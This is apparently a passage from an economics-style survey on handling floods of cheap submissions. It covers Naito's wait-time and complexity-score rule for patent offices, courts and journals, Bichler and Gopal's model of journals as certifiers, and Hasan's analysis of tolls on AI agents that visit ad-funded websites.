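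*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) proposes a rule for patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit and a mistake can do serious harm. It would require submitters to verify their identity and give some of their time. Naito notes that reviewers' work equals the number of submissions multiplied by the time each takes. If this work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers offsets only 2.6 years of growth.

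Limiting the number of submissions isn't enough if applicants respond by making each one longer. Naito therefore proposes a score based on features that a computer can count, such as a patent application's pages, claims and references. To calculate it, divide each count by the past median for that feature, raise any result below 1 to 1, and multiply the results. An application at twice the median on all three features scores 2 × 2 × 2, or 8. One with ten times the median number of pages but very few claims and references scores 10, because small counts can't offset a large one.

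Submissions with high scores, and those beyond a person's allowance, go through a slower route. Qian and Yu's two-track scheme similarly gives applicants an alternative route. The submitter has to wait at an office that checks their identity at the start and end of the wait. If the basic wait is two hours, a submission at eight times the allowed score requires 16 hours. This resembles computational postage for email, except that a spammer can't use other people's hijacked computers to meet the requirement.

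Naito prefers making submitters wait to charging them a fee, because wealth varies between people far more than time does. Rich submitters can still pay others to wait for them, so the rule mainly deters people who send many low-value submissions. At $30 an hour, a two-hour wait costs $60, enough to deter someone who expects to gain $50 from each submission. But if a submission is worth $10,000 and requires twice the basic wait, the basic wait would have to exceed 166 hours to deter it.

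In Naito's simulations, the scheme usually delayed the point at which work outgrew reviewers' capacity, with a median delay of three years. But the inputs are assumptions. If applicants learned to get around the score within about six years, the scheme beat hiring and training more reviewers in fewer than half of the simulations. Patent applicants found a similar workaround after the European Patent Office raised its fees for extra claims in 2008. They filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection.

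Waiting is also hardest for disabled people, people who live far from an office and people in poor countries. Naito presents the rule only as proof that volume can be limited without judging content or using reviewers' time, and doesn't recommend it in this form. If only one country adopted the rule, it might lose applicants to others, and the rule may not be legal. The American patent office tried to limit the number of claims in 2007 but withdrew that rule in 2009 after a legal challenge.

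STOC makes a milder demand on people's time by requiring an author to explain each paper in a video. Spending an hour on each video is a small burden for someone with one good paper but a large one for someone with 50. The videos are also of some use to reviewers, unlike an hour in a waiting room, although AI may soon be able to produce convincing ones.

### Changing what reviewers reward

None of these rules ensures that people do better work. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) model journals as certifiers. Readers take a journal's acceptance of a paper as a sign that it is worth their attention. In their model, authors divide their effort between substance and presentation, and how strongly reviewers respond to each determines whether a journal encourages more substance than an automated check would.

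AI can draw effort away from the work that matters, as in Qiu and colleagues' model of job applicants. Suppose an hour of research raises a paper's chance of acceptance by 4 percentage points and an hour of polishing raises it by 3. The author does more research. If AI then triples the effect of polishing, to 9 points an hour, the author polishes instead, even though reviewers judge papers the same way as before.

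Bichler and Gopal suggest that journals commit to judging a paper's contribution separately from its presentation. The drawback is that good presentation can also be a sign of an able author. The commitment should help researchers who write in a second language, and one journal can make it without the others. But it doesn't limit the number of submissions, so false identities remain as much of a problem as before.

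Automated checks are useful mainly against flawed papers, because a correct but unimportant paper passes them and still takes an expert's time. Bichler and Gopal therefore advise journals to spend on whichever kind of screening fits the papers they receive. They describe an experiment in which AI referees that read only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed papers, but also 10 of the 16 corrected versions.

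If enough bad papers get through, good authors may stop submitting. Suppose a journal accepts 30 of 100 good papers and 10 of 500 bad ones, so that 75% of what it publishes is good. If half the good authors leave, it publishes 15 good papers and 10 bad ones, and the share falls to 60%. Acceptance is then worth less to the remaining good authors, and more of them leave. In the model, the journal's reputation can collapse suddenly once the number of bad papers passes a certain point. The same could happen to a badge for freelancers or a list of recommended apps.

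### Tolls for agents

Websites also have to decide how to treat AI agents that visit on behalf of users. Many sites depend on advertising, and agents don't buy things because of advertisements. *AI Agents and the Attention Lemons Problem in Two-Sided Ad Markets* (Hasan, 2025) models advertisers who know what share of views come from agents but can't tell which ones. If a human view is worth *v* and a share *a* of views come from agents, advertisers pay *v*(1 − *a*) per view. If a fifth of views come from agents, the price of every view falls by a fifth, including views by people.

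Users don't consider this loss when they decide whether to send an agent. Suppose a human visit earns a site 2 cents from advertising, and an agent would save one user 3 cents' worth of time and another user 1 cent's worth. If both send agents, they gain 4 cents in total and the site loses 4. If the site blocks agents, nobody gains or loses. If it charges agents 2 cents a visit, only the first user sends one. That user gains 1 cent after paying, and the site earns as much as it did without agents.

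Hasan finds that charging agents is always better for a single publisher than blocking them or doing nothing, so a toll is easier to introduce than a shared quota or a system of signals. The toll works for the same reason as the prices in Imas and Krishnan's simulated market.

But a site has to recognise agents before it can charge them, and an agent that poses as a person can get in free. A site that could reliably tell agents from people could also sell advertisers only the human views, which would remove much of the problem in Hasan's model. Tolls therefore seem more practical if the site offers agents something in return, such as a fast connection with accurate prices and stock levels.

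Tolls can also make agents less useful to buyers. Comparing 50 sellers at 2 cents each costs $1, which hardly matters to someone buying a car but would deter someone buying a $5 cable. A very high toll would give sellers with high prices another way to keep out programs that compare prices.
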